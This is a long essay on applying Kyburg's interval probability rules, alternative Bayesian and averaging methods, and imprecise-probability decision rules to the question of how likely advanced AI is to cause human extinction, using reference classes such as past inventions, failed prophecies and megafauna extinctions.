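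Finding more classes is unlikely to help. When two intervals on the list don't overlap, as with predictions and megafauna, no additional interval can narrow the answer under Kyburg's strength rule. The cover must include any new interval that conflicts with either of them, and an interval that conflicts with neither must contain both, so it is at least as wide as the cover. The modified algorithm might trim the ends of the cover slightly, but the cover would still span the gap between the two intervals. To narrow the answer substantially, the reasoner needs a class that removes one of the two intervals by specificity or richness.

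### Which species figure?

Freitas-Groff lists many other figures for species, and each gives a different result when combined with the inventions and predictions of case 1:

| Species figure, taken as exact | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera lost, per great ape genus | 0.168 | [0, 0.168] |
| All mammal species projected to die out within a century | 0.159 | [0, 0.159] |
| Megafauna species lost, per great ape species | 0.0625 | [0, 0.0625] |
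| Large and medium-sized mammals lost, per great ape species | 0.043 | exactly 0.043 |
| Projected loss of mammal species, per great ape species | 0.020 | exactly 0.020 |

If an exact figure is above 0.045, it conflicts with the record of predictions, and the result is an interval from 0 up to that figure. If it is below 0.045, it lies inside both zero-event intervals, so there is no conflict and the rule of strength selects the figure itself. A zero-event class therefore sets the lower limit at 0 only if no other interval lies wholly inside its own.

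A reasoner who counts mammals above 10 kilograms instead of above 44 would conclude that the probability of AI catastrophe is exactly 4.3 per cent. This precision is spurious because the reasoner has treated the eight living great ape species as the whole class of capable newcomers. If they are only a sample, the species interval is about [0.0003, 0.32], and combining it with the intervals for inventions and predictions gives [0, 0.32].

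### Changing the acceptance level

A stricter acceptance level raises the limits from inventions and predictions:

| Case | 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0.030] | [0, 0.045] | [0, 0.067] |
| 2 | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |
| 3 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 4 | [0, 0.0625] | [0, 0.0625] | exactly 0.0625 |
| 5, Kyburg's rule | [0, 0.95] | [0, 0.98] | [0, 0.99] |
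| 5, modified algorithm | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |

Case 1 changes as expected, although its upper limit at the 5 per cent level is too small to count as a significant probability on Kyburg's principle. The level applies to each record separately, so someone who wants a combined risk of at most 1 per cent from three records would have to accept each at a third of a per cent. This raises the upper limit in case 1 to 0.055.

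Case 2 looks stable partly because the megafauna figures were entered as fixed numbers. In the manual for the 1990 program, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg advise users to enter raw counts where possible, because the program treats any interval entered directly as valid at every confidence level. If the reasoner instead uses the count of human-sized mammals, 41 losses among 113 species, the upper limit in case 2 rises only modestly, from 0.46 at the 5 per cent level to 0.52 at the 0.1 per cent level.

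Case 4 shows a real fault, because the reasoner can make her conclusion more precise by demanding a smaller risk of error, without gathering any new evidence. If she accepts only a risk of error below about 0.16 per cent, the limit from a hundred failed predictions exceeds 0.0625. The figure for great apes then no longer conflicts with that limit, and the answer shrinks from an interval to a single number.

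### One extinction more or less

Small changes in the evidence can have equally large effects. Kyburg admits in *In Defence of Intervals* (1988) that this sensitivity is a weak point of his theory. In his example, between 49.9 and 50.2 per cent of zinc balls are red, and between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent of heavy balls are red. The second interval lies inside the first, so it is the probability that a heavy zinc ball is red. If the figures for heavy balls were instead 49.8 to 50.1 per cent, the intervals would conflict, and under his rules at that time the probability would widen to [0, 1].

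The 1991 cover rule fixes this example, because the cover of the two conflicting intervals is only [0.498, 0.502]. It doesn't help when the conflicting intervals are far apart, as they are for AI catastrophe.

Suppose the reasoner takes no position on what caused the extinctions of the human-sized mammals, so her interval for them is [0, 0.49]. This interval contains the intervals for inventions and predictions, so it has no effect, and the answer is [0, 0.045]. If she then becomes convinced that humans caused just one of the 41 extinctions, the lower end of her interval rises from 0 to about 0.00004. The interval now conflicts with the other two, and the answer becomes [0, 0.49], with an upper limit about eleven times as high as before.

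Kyburg suggested two ways to deal with such jumps. One was to ignore differences beyond a certain number of decimal places, which the 1990 program sets to four by default. At that setting, one extinction caused by humans would make no difference, but a second would raise the lower end to 0.0009 and cause the same jump. With two decimal places, the jump would come at the fourth extinction and be no smaller.

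He also suggested treating the conflict as a sign that we need more direct evidence. Someone who needs great precision about heavy zinc balls, for example, should examine some. For AI, this would mean observing what happens to people after a more capable AI arrives, but that evidence would come too late to help them decide whether to build one.

Supposing that such an AI arrives has a similar effect on the answer. Without this supposition, the megafauna interval becomes [0, 0.67], which no longer conflicts with anything, and the result in case 2 drops to [0, 0.045]. If the reasoner then learned that someone had built the AI, her upper limit would return to 0.67. It makes sense for this news to raise her estimate, but the rise would be just as large if she had already thought the AI almost certain to arrive, provided that her remaining doubt kept the lower end at 0.

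### Earlier versions of the rules

Kyburg changed his mind about deadlocks several times, and his successive versions yield very different results for the three intervals of case 2. Applied to that case, his 1988 treatment of the heavy zinc balls would yield [0, 1], because none of the three classes displaces the others and there is no record for their overlap.

The product method, which Loui devised and Kyburg endorsed for a time, would give a much lower upper limit. It multiplies the odds that correspond to the upper limits, which are about 0.047 for predictions, 0.058 for inventions and 2.03 for megafauna. The product is about 0.0056, which converts to the interval [0, 0.0055]. The 1990 program also includes a version of this method that first discards any interval with a narrower one inside it. That removes the record of inventions and gives [0, 0.087].

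The upper limit of 0.0055 is about 1/120 of the 0.67 from the cover rule, and lower than the limit from any of the three records. The method treats every class with no events as further independent evidence of safety, so adding another hundred failed prophecies as a separate class would multiply the odds by 0.047 again. The reasoner could make the danger look as small as she liked by splitting one record of harmless cases into several, which is a good reason to reject the method here.

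The cover rule's assumption that the overlap is no more extreme than the classes themselves is also arbitrary. In case 2 it excludes all values above 0.67, although the danger from an AI might be higher because it understands people better than any human hunter understood mammoths. In his late-1980s paper, Kyburg wrote of such deadlocks that "no completely general procedure seems credible". The cover rule is easier to defend as a convention than as a factual claim about the overlap.

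### What a narrow interval would require

Someone who wants a low and narrow interval, such as [0, 0.045], has to keep the species record from raising the upper limit. She can reject the comparison between AI and a more capable species, not assume that such an AI will arrive, or argue that the evidence doesn't show that humans caused even one of the extinctions, though this last position is hard to defend. She must also defend the record of the prophets, which supplies her upper limit. Without it, the limit rises to 0.055, or to 0.40 if AI counts as a whole category of inventions.

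An interval such as [0.34, 0.67], which puts the danger much higher, requires excluding the zero-event classes. The reasoner has a reasonable case for excluding them. None of the 81 inventions was an agent more capable than people, so if she supposes that AI will be one, their harmlessness may be as irrelevant to its danger as the harmlessness of pencils is to the danger of bombs. As with the pencils, Kyburg's three rules don't allow this exclusion, so she would have to make it when choosing her vocabulary. She would also have to show that humans caused nearly all the extinctions, and that hundreds of species count as separate cases even though they all met the same newcomer.

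A more cautious choice of inputs gives the reasoner a wide interval, but one that changes less when her assumptions change. If she leaves out the prophets, treats AI as a category of inventions, and takes no position on what killed the human-sized mammals, her two intervals are [0, 0.40] and [0, 0.49]. These are nested, so the answer is [0, 0.40]. If she accepts that humans caused at least one of the extinctions, the intervals conflict and the answer becomes [0, 0.49], a much smaller jump than before. Across acceptance levels from 5 to 0.1 per cent, the upper limit ranges from 0.28 to 0.52. If she drops the supposition that a more capable AI will arrive, the answer at the 1 per cent level is [0, 0.40] whatever she thinks about the extinctions.

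## Do the rules clash with Bayesian updating, and what would other methods return?

A Bayesian updates by conditioning. When she learns a fact, her new probability for a statement is the one she had already given it on the supposition that the fact was true. In 1977 Isaac Levi published an example in which Kyburg's rules give a set of probabilities that nobody could reach by conditioning.

### Petersen the Swede

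In Seidenfeld's version of the Petersen example, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, a reasoner wants to know whether Petersen, a Swede who lives in Malmö, is a Protestant. She knows that 90 per cent of Swedes are Protestants, and that the share among Swedish residents of Malmö is 85, 91 or 95 per cent, but not which. Since 0.90 lies between 0.85 and 0.95, under the strength rule she ignores Malmö and uses the exact figure for Swedes.

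She may later rule out some of the possible figures for Malmö. Kyburg's rules then give these results:

| Possible shares in Malmö | Probability that Petersen is a Protestant |
|---|---|
| 85, 91 or 95 per cent | 0.90 |
| 85 or 91 per cent | 0.90 |
| 85 or 95 per cent | 0.90 |
| 85 per cent | 0.85 |
| 91 per cent | 0.91 |
| 95 per cent | 0.95 |

No prior produces all six. Suppose she begins with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* for the shares 85, 91 and 95 per cent. If she rules out 95, her probability that Petersen is a Protestant is a weighted average of 0.85 and 0.91. That average is 0.90 only if *b* is five times *a*. If she rules out 91 instead, the average of 0.85 and 0.95 is 0.90 only if *c* equals *a*. The three probabilities must therefore be 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7. But then her probability before ruling anything out is

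(0.85 + 5 × 0.91 + 0.95)/7 ≈ 0.907,

and Kyburg's rules require 0.90. The chance that the share is 85 per cent can offset the chance that it is 91, or the chance that it is 95, but not both together.

The discrepancy is small here but can be larger with other figures. If half of all Swedes were Protestants and the possible shares in Malmö were 10, 90 and 95 per cent, the same calculation would give 0.64 instead of 0.50.

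Levi concluded that the strength rule was wrong. He held that a frequency in a class fixes a person's probability only if we know that someone picked that person from the class at random. Seidenfeld draws a more general lesson about dilation, which occurs when every possible answer to a question would widen an interval. For example, a reasoner who has only rough figures for every Swedish town will get a wider interval wherever Petersen turns out to live, unless she keeps the exact figure for Swedes. According to Seidenfeld, choosing a reference class for its precision in this way is inconsistent with conditioning, even for Bayesians who use sets of priors.

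### Kyburg's reply

Kyburg accepted that his rules were inconsistent with conditioning and chose to give up conditioning. *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* reworks the example with a firm that makes three types of measuring instrument. Type A is accurate between 88.5 and 88.9 per cent of the time, type B between 90.5 and 90.9, and type C between 91.5 and 91.9. The overall figure for the three types is between 89.9 and 90.1 per cent. Someone who doesn't know which type made a measurement should surely use the overall figure. Under Kyburg's rules, she still uses it after learning that the instrument was not type C, or that it was not type B. By the same reasoning as for Petersen, her probability before learning either fact would then have to be at least 0.902, which is outside the overall range. Kyburg defends the example's odd statistics by pointing out that they may be all the manufacturer publishes.

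His main argument is still that the narrowest classes have too little data to be useful. If they always took priority, nobody could say that the next toss of a coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, because the frequency of heads in the class containing only that toss is either 0 or 1. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* (1983, online 2022), Kyburg similarly argues that applying Levi's requirement of random selection generally leads to trivial results.

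The best-known argument for conditioning involves a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. In a simplified version of Kyburg's example, the reasoner's probability for *T*, supposing that *S* is true, is between 0.25 and 0.67, but if she learns *S*, she will change it to between 0.70 and 0.80. A bettor who knows this pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if *T* is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if *S* is false. If *S* is true, he sells her an identical ticket for 70 cents and keeps the 20-cent difference. With a small side bet against *S*, he can also guarantee a profit if *S* is false.

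Kyburg answers that she doesn't have to accept the bets. Her interval permits a sale at 50 cents but does not require one. Even a bookmaker who has to accept every bet at his posted odds may post new odds when he gets new evidence. Kyburg adds that this case could not arise under his rules, because they depart from conditioning only where the strength rule applies.

This reply shows that the reasoner can avoid a sure loss, but not that her probabilities are sensible. When she learns that the share in Malmö is not 95 per cent, she rules out the figure most favourable to Petersen's being a Protestant. It is strange that her probability stays at 0.90. This objection doesn't assume that she has a prior, so Kyburg can't dismiss it by rejecting priors.

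In *You can only become coherent by ‘converting’ non-Bayesianly*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses a 1990 paper in which Fahiem Bacchus, Kyburg and Mariam Thalos argue that under certain conditions it is never rational to change one's beliefs by conditioning. Mayo adds that Bayesians themselves have tended to disown Dutch book arguments.

### The trouble with priors

Kyburg also argued that priors can prevent people from learning from frequencies. For example, the man who gave purple balls probabilities of 0.01 and then 0.02 must think there is at most about a 1 in 6,000 chance that more than 80 per cent of the balls drawn in the long run will be purple.

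Suppose the first sixteen balls are all purple. At a 10 per cent risk of error, Kyburg would accept that the long-run rate is between 0.80 and 1. The man's expected rate depends on the exact shape of his prior. With a beta distribution, a standard choice that fits both of his opinions, it is still only about 0.15. A Bayesian can reply that his prior was unreasonable, but his two opinions didn't look unreasonable at the start, and it is hard to see which he should have rejected in advance.

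A Bayesian who wants to avoid such commitments can use a set of priors, but a very large set can stop her from learning anything. Suppose each prior is equivalent to having seen *m* imaginary inventions, a share *r* of which ended humanity. After 81 real, harmless inventions, that prior gives an expected rate of *rm*/(*m* + 81). If she puts no limit on *m*, some priors are so strong that 81 inventions barely change them, and her interval remains 0 to 1. Philosophers call this inertia. Peden defends Kyburg's theory partly because it avoids this problem by using the zero-event formula, which narrows the interval without a prior.

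She can avoid inertia by limiting *m*. If she allows priors worth at most two imaginary inventions, her highest expected rate is 2/83, or 0.024. If she allows ten, it is 10/91, or 0.11. The record doesn't determine the limit on *m*, just as it doesn't determine Kyburg's acceptance level.

### Does the objection affect the AI result?

Levi's contradiction arises only when the rules return narrow answers. Almost all the combined intervals for AI start at 0, and a Bayesian could agree with all of these by putting the risk at 1 per cent throughout. The exceptions are the single numbers, such as the 4.3 per cent from the great apes, which were already suspect.

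But the way the intervals change does conflict with conditioning. News that someone has built an AI more capable than people raises the reasoner's upper limit from 0.045 to 0.67, even if she already thought there was a 90 per cent chance of this happening. Under conditioning, learning *E* can't raise the probability of *A* above *P*(*A*)/*P*(*E*), so her limit could rise only to 0.045/0.9, or 0.05.

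The Bayesian is right about this case, because news she fully expected shouldn't change her view so much. If she instead averaged the two upper limits, with 90 per cent of the weight on 0.67, her limit before the AI arrived would be about 0.61. Kyburg could accept this calculation only if the 90 per cent came from known frequencies, and nobody has such frequencies for the arrival of advanced AI. A follower of Kyburg should therefore report the interval calculated by assuming the AI has arrived, and treat the low figure calculated without that assumption as unreliable.

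Under Levi's own requirement, neither record would fix a probability, because nobody picked AI at random from a list of inventions or humanity at random from a list of species. The reasoner would have to get her probabilities elsewhere.

### Reichenbach's narrowest class

For species, Reichenbach's advice selects the hominins and gives a precise frequency. It is 100 per cent if *Homo sapiens* wiped out all five lineages and 20 per cent if it wiped out only the Neanderthals. A reasoner who thinks five cases are too few to be reliable would return to mammals of human size, of which 36 per cent died out.

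Reichenbach's advice doesn't help her choose between the record of dangerous inventions, which gives a frequency of 0, and the record for species, because neither class contains the other. She gets single numbers only by ignoring sampling error, and she then has to judge which samples are large enough, because a frequency of 100 per cent from five cases is a poor basis for certainty.

### Averaging the classes

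Freitas-Groff uses every class and takes weighted averages, first within each class and then across them. He gives the most weight to species displaced by more capable ones, followed by known extinction hazards, and much less to the others. These are his figures for the probability of extinction over fifty years:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
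| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems to date | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction hazards | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes pooled | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The two pooled figures come from the same evidence but differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The arithmetic mean of two numbers is half their sum, so a large number dominates a small one. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, so a very small number lowers it sharply. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10 per cent and one in a million is about 5 per cent, and the geometric mean is about 0.03 per cent. If the smaller figure falls to one in 100 million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of ten.

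Most of the gap in Freitas-Groff's results comes from the two classes he weights most heavily. If he had used only those two, weighted equally, the arithmetic mean would have been about 3.3 per cent and the geometric mean about 0.014 per cent. The hazards class would make the geometric mean far lower than the figure for species.

A single zero also makes a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next lowest figure in the class. That figure can then strongly affect the result. He describes the whole exercise as rough. At least one entry in the table must be wrong, because the geometric mean for AI systems, 0.139 per cent, is higher than the largest figure it is supposed to average, 0.104 per cent.

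If exactly one reference class is the right guide, and each weight is the probability that its class is the right one, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The 3.75 per cent is therefore easier to defend than the 0.032 per cent, provided one accepts the weights. Freitas-Groff uses a version of the geometric mean based on odds. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining several people's opinions, but combining reference classes is a different problem.

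Both averages also include evidence that Kyburg would exclude. The class of product defects contains recalled cars and meat, drugs withdrawn from sale, and a US standard for acceptable cancer risk. Its figures range from about 1 in 5 billion to 58.5 per cent. None of these defects is human extinction, so the class has the wrong target property, but it still affects an average in proportion to its weight. However, averaging avoids one problem with Kyburg's rules, because small changes in the data usually change the answer only slightly.

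### The value nearest one half

Jon Williamson's objective Bayesianism also produces a single number, but its starting point can be an interval like Kyburg's. Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, a paper that Williamson co-wrote, explain that a person's degrees of belief should satisfy the constraints set by her evidence and otherwise be as equivocal as possible. For a simple yes-or-no question, the most equivocal value is one half. She therefore picks the value in the interval nearest to 0.5:

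| Interval from Kyburg's rules | Degree of belief |
|---|---|
| Inventions and predictions, [0, 0.045] | 0.045 |
| With great apes, [0, 0.0625] | 0.0625 |
| Cautious inputs, [0, 0.40] | 0.40 |
| With megafauna, [0, 0.67] | 0.50 |
| With hominins, [0, 1] | 0.50 |

When the interval lies entirely below one half, this method returns the upper limit. For the 81 harmless inventions, that limit is about nine times the Jeffreys estimate. The method also returns 50 per cent for both [0, 0.67] and [0, 1], so a person who believes that AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction might have either interval, or no evidence at all.

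Her answer also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If "AI causes human extinction" is one of her basic statements, the most equivocal probability is one half. She could instead treat it as a combination of two basic statements, that a more capable AI arrives and that such an AI would kill everyone. The most equivocal belief would then give each of the four combinations of true and false a probability of one quarter. An interval of [0, 0.67] for extinction allows both values, so this change would lower her answer from 0.50 to 0.25 without any new evidence.

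Williamson's method needs no weights for the classes, but the choice of basic statements can affect the answer as much as weights do. Kyburg also has to choose a vocabulary, but his theory assigns the interval [0, 1] to any statement the reasoner knows nothing about, whether it is simple or compound.

### A prior over the classes

A more conventional Bayesian could treat the choice of reference class as one more unknown. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only two classes could be the right guide to AI. If the right class is dangerous inventions, the risk is the Jeffreys estimate of 0.006. If it is species that met humans, the risk is 0.50, the share of megafauna species lost. Let *w* be her probability that the species class is the right one. The risk is then

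0.50*w* + 0.006(1 − *w*).

| Probability that species are the right guide | Resulting risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% |

The answer is roughly half of *w*, unless *w* is very small. The record of inventions has little effect, because replacing its 0.006 with 0 would lower the risk by at most 0.6 percentage points. Freitas-Groff's pooled 3.75 per cent corresponds to a *w* of about 6 per cent, and an estimate above 10 per cent requires a *w* above about 19 per cent. Two people who agree about every case in both records can therefore reach very different conclusions if they disagree about *w*.

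An insurer could check such weights against later deaths, but nobody can check them against human extinctions. If the species comparison applies only after AI surpasses people, years without a catastrophe before then would barely change the reasoner's prior for *w*.

The method is still helpful as a way of stating assumptions, because it exposes the judgement that matters most and lets other people substitute their own. It also allows her to be vague. If she says only that *w* is between 5 and 50 per cent, the risk is between about 3 and 25 per cent. This range is much narrower than Kyburg's [0, 0.67] and excludes zero. But the extra precision comes entirely from her limits on *w*, which she can't support with any known frequency.

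### Everyone has to choose a class

Hájek argues that other theories of probability face versions of the reference class problem, which people often treat as a defect only of frequency theories. Under the classical theory, one must first choose a set of equally possible cases. The propensity theory treats a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so one must decide which features define the set-up. In a logical theory such as Carnap's, the probability depends on the evidence and on the language used to describe it.

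Subjectivists avoid the reference class problem only if they don't require beliefs to match known frequencies. Hájek replies that their theory then gives no reason to use probabilities as a guide to life. He concludes that any theory that avoids the problem has too little content to guide anyone's reasoning.

Hájek distinguishes two questions about reference classes. The first is what an event's probability really is when different classes give different figures. He answers that all probabilities are conditional. Alice has one probability of dying given her age and another given her heart condition, and these don't contradict each other. Likewise, AI catastrophe could have a low probability given that AI is a dangerous invention and a high one given that it is a more capable species. The second question is which of these conditional probabilities someone should rely on when she has to act.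 Hájek concedes that his answer to the first question doesn't settle the second.

Kyburg's rules are an attempt to answer the second question, as are the weights in an average or a prior. For AI, his cover rule returns an interval whose width reflects the disagreement between the records of inventions and species. To get a single number from the other methods, someone has to resolve that disagreement by choosing weights, basic statements, or what counts as a reliable sample. They may have good reasons for their choice, but those reasons have to come from outside the two records.

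## Can a decision rest on so wide an interval?

Kyburg wanted probabilities to affect what people do. In his 1988 report on intervals, he writes that even an uncertain person should ordinarily be able to rule out some actions. He thought the subjective theory doesn't allow this, because someone free to choose her probabilities can justify almost any action. He added that a reason to avoid one action need not be a reason to take a particular alternative.

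The records of inventions, predictions and large mammals together gave an interval from 0 to 0.67, assuming that an AI more capable than people arrives. Suppose a reasoner who accepts this interval can buy a precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 units, which represents everything that AI catastrophe would destroy.

### From probability to expected loss

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution. If she goes without it, her expected loss is 100*p*, which could be anything from 0 to 67. If she buys it, she loses exactly 1. The two choices are equally good when *p* is 0.01, which lies inside her interval.

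Kyburg (1986), in *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision*, proposes rejecting an option if another has a better expected result under every distribution that the evidence allows. He suspected that rationality alone might take us no further, though he thought rules based on the worst case were sometimes appropriate. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several such rules, including these three:

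| Rule | Technical name | Verdict on the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance: reject an option only if another is better at every value in the interval | Maximality | None |
| Permissive rule: allow any option that is best at some value in the interval | E-admissibility | Either choice is allowed |
| Worst-case rule: choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad | Γ-maximin | Buy it |

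Dominance does not settle the choice, because going without is better when *p* is below 0.01 and buying is better when it is above. For the same reason, the permissive rule allows both. The worst-case rule favors buying, because going without has a possible expected loss of 67, while buying has a certain loss of 1.

Dominance and the permissive rule always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are more. In an example adapted from Troffaes, a coin lands heads between 28 and 70 per cent of the time, and a gambler must choose one of three bets:

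- 4 on tails and nothing on heads
- 3 on heads and 2 on tails
- 2.35 either way

The sure 2.35 never has the highest expected value. If the probability of heads is below 0.4, the tails bet is worth more than 2.4, and otherwise the mixed bet is worth at least 2.4. The permissive rule therefore excludes the sure payment. Dominance keeps it, because neither of the other bets beats it across the whole interval. The worst-case rule selects it, because the mixed bet might be worth only 2.28. Someone who follows the worst-case rule can therefore choose an option that doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability in her interval.

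Peden describes a stricter form of dominance from Kyburg's later work, which rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. This rule is too weak to reject some options that are worse at every value of *p*. For example, a useless precaution that adds 1 to the loss has an expected loss of 1 to 68, compared with 0 to 67 for doing nothing. The rule doesn't reject the precaution because the two ranges overlap.

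### What a lower limit of zero does

Suppose the precaution costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L*, and the probability of catastrophe lies between *l* and *u*. Dominance requires the precaution only if *c* is less than *lL*, and rules it out only if *c* is more than *uL*. When *l* is 0, *lL* is also 0, however large the loss, so dominance can never require a precaution that has a net cost.

For a loss of 100, the intervals calculated earlier give these limits:

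| Interval | Dominance requires the precaution if it costs less than | Dominance rules it out if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions and predictions, [0, 0.045] | never requires it | 4.5 |
| Cautious inputs, [0, 0.40] | never requires it | 40 |
| Cautious inputs, with at least one extinction due to humans, [0, 0.49] | never requires it | 49 |
| With megafauna, [0, 0.67] | never requires it | 67 |
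| Megafauna alone, [0.34, 0.67] | 34 | 67 |

The interval from 0 to 0.67 barely passes Kyburg's test, because it rules out only precautions that would sacrifice more than two thirds of what extinction would destroy. Few proposals could sacrifice that much, though giving up advanced AI forever might, if it meant losing most of what the future could hold.

Dominance can still require a precaution whose ordinary benefits exceed its cost. If better computer security at AI companies costs 1 unit and prevents 2 units of loss from ordinary theft, it is worth buying even if AI poses no risk of extinction.

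The upper limits in the table are also unstable. As shown earlier, accepting that humans caused a single extinction raises an upper limit from 0.045 to 0.49. It also raises the price above which dominance rules out a precaution from 4.5 to 49.

### Acting on the worst case

Under the worst-case rule, it is worth paying up to 67 for a fully effective precaution, just as it would be if the probability of catastrophe were exactly 0.67. Any doubt about the interval's upper limit therefore makes the decision doubtful too.

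Under other rules, the same evidence justifies a different maximum price. Minimax regret, another of Kyburg's candidates, favors the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. A reasoner who buys the precaution at price *c* has a regret of at most *c*, which occurs if the risk turns out to be 0. If she doesn't buy it, her regret is at most 67 − *c*, so she should buy at any price below 33.5. A reasoner who considered only the best case would never buy, because in that case there is no risk.

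Kyburg seems to use different rules in different examples. His advice on dollar tickets, which permits any price up to the upper limit, follows the dominance rule. But in his 1988 report, he advises against staking more than two dollars to win eight on a five with a die that shows a five on 20 to 30 per cent of rolls. A bet at those odds breaks even at a probability of 0.20, the lower limit, so this advice follows the worst-case rule. The dominance rule would have allowed a stake of three dollars to win seven.

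Peden objects that a worst-case reasoner would take a certain £1.10 over a lottery that costs £1 and offers a 99 per cent chance of a billion pounds. That is true if the reasoner compares worst outcomes, but Kyburg's version compares worst expected results, and a known 99 per cent chance of a billion pounds has an expected value of £990 million. The objection does apply to Kyburg's version if the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 99 per cent. Peden prefers to choose a single "practical probability" from the interval and calculate with that, while keeping this speculation separate from the evidence. But in the case of the precaution against AI, the evidence permits choosing either 0.005, which would make the precaution not worth buying, or 0.02, which would make it worth buying.

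The worst-case rule does not always favour intervention, because the result also depends on how well the precaution works. If a measure costs 1 and removes 90 per cent of the risk, its worst expected loss is 1 + 6.7 = 7.7, so under the rule it is better than a measure that costs 20 and removes all of the risk. But suppose a measure costs 1 and might either halve the risk or raise it by a tenth. Its worst expected loss is 1 + 73.7 = 74.7, which is more than the 67 from doing nothing, so under the rule it is better to do nothing.

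A worst-case reasoner can also miss a sure gain by taking decisions one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a problem from Adam Elga about two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse, so anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5. A worst-case reasoner who considers each bet separately refuses both, because each might have an expected value of −10, but she would accept both if she considered them together. Likewise, a government that uses the worst-case rule should compare whole packages of AI policies, since the risks of one measure may offset those of another.

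### Is the width a fault?

Jon Williamson, whose method selects the value nearest one half, argues that intervals lead to indecision because they make so many options impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, because one reason for using imprecise probabilities is to represent cases where the evidence doesn't settle which option is better.

An agent whose intervals are too wide for it to decide can narrow them by accepting a greater risk of error. Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, give the example of an agent that finds a berry. Eating a good berry is worth 10 and eating a bad one −30. Not eating is worth −10 if the agent gets hungry later and 0 otherwise. The agent has eaten four berries, all of them good, and it got hungry on three of the 14 trips when it ate nothing. At 99 per cent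 confidence, eating is worth between about −16 and 10 and not eating between −5.5 and 0. These ranges overlap, so the agent can't decide. At 75 per cent confidence, eating is worth between 0 and 10 and not eating between −3 and −1.5. The ranges no longer overlap, and the agent should eat.

The stakes limit how far the level can be relaxed, as they did for Sam and Sally's bet. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 calls for a risk of error below about 1 per cent. If no level that strict settles whether to take the precaution, the evidence doesn't require either choice.

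For AI, accepting more error wouldn't help anyway, because the interval is wide mainly because the classes disagree, not because the samples are small.

Kyburg's reason for basing decisions on frequencies is also weaker here. He argued that decisions going against known frequencies will almost certainly lose in the long run. An insurer can rely on this because it sells thousands of policies, but humanity can go extinct only once, so it has no series of trials to average over.

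The interval accurately reflects what the frequencies show. Whether to take the precaution depends on whether the risk is above or below 1 per cent, and these records can't settle that. Replacing the interval with a single number would add no evidence and would hide how much is missing. But someone who has to choose now needs more than the interval, such as an attitude to worst cases or a judgement about AI that doesn't come from counting cases.

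### Declining to act

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a firmer conclusion from the lack of evidence. They argue that governments should not restrict AI development based on such probabilities, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". They also warn against multiplying a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, for example, the worst-case rule justifies any finite sacrifice to prevent it whenever the upper limit of the probability is above zero.

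Dominance supports part of this conclusion. When the lower limit is 0, it requires only precautions that would be worth taking even if there were no risk. But it rules out another precaution only if it wouldn't be worth taking even with the risk at the upper limit. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on those who want to limit people's freedom, so they go further and reject restrictions.

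One reader replied beneath the essay, asking what justified its confidence that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to make things worse if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also suggested that policies should be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Together, the essay's test and the reader's amount to dominance, because expected loss changes in a straight line as *p* rises, so a policy that is better at both ends of the interval is better everywhere in between. The precaution against AI fails the essay's test because it incurs a loss when the risk is 0, and doing nothing fails the reader's test because its expected loss could be 67.

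Declining to act is also a decision, and it relies on the same poor evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call it unwise to make world-changing policy on so little evidence, but building an AI more capable than people would also change the world. Their burden of evidence is a political principle, not a result about probability. It is reasonable where a restriction mainly protects people from their own choices, but less convincing where some people's choices put everyone else at risk. Drug companies, for instance, usually have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it.

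Another comment beneath the essay raises a difficulty for both sides. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk. One can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such clear baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. The record of past inventions has the same problem. Those inventions proved harmless while people took precautions, so one can't tell from their record how dangerous they would have been without any.

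### Evidence that would help

More examples of harmless inventions or failed prophecies would not narrow the interval. Research into what killed the large mammals could change the upper limit, but the lower limit would stay at 0 as long as the calculation includes the zero-event classes.

Tests of AI systems could lower the upper limit more directly. Kyburg points out that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. AI can't kill everyone unless people fail to stop it. If they fail at most 5 per cent of the time, the probability that a single attempt to stop an AI ends in catastrophe is at most 0.05. But over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 0.64, close to the present upper limit. The tests would also have to involve systems like the one people fear, and nobody can safely test an AI that might be able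 to kill everyone.

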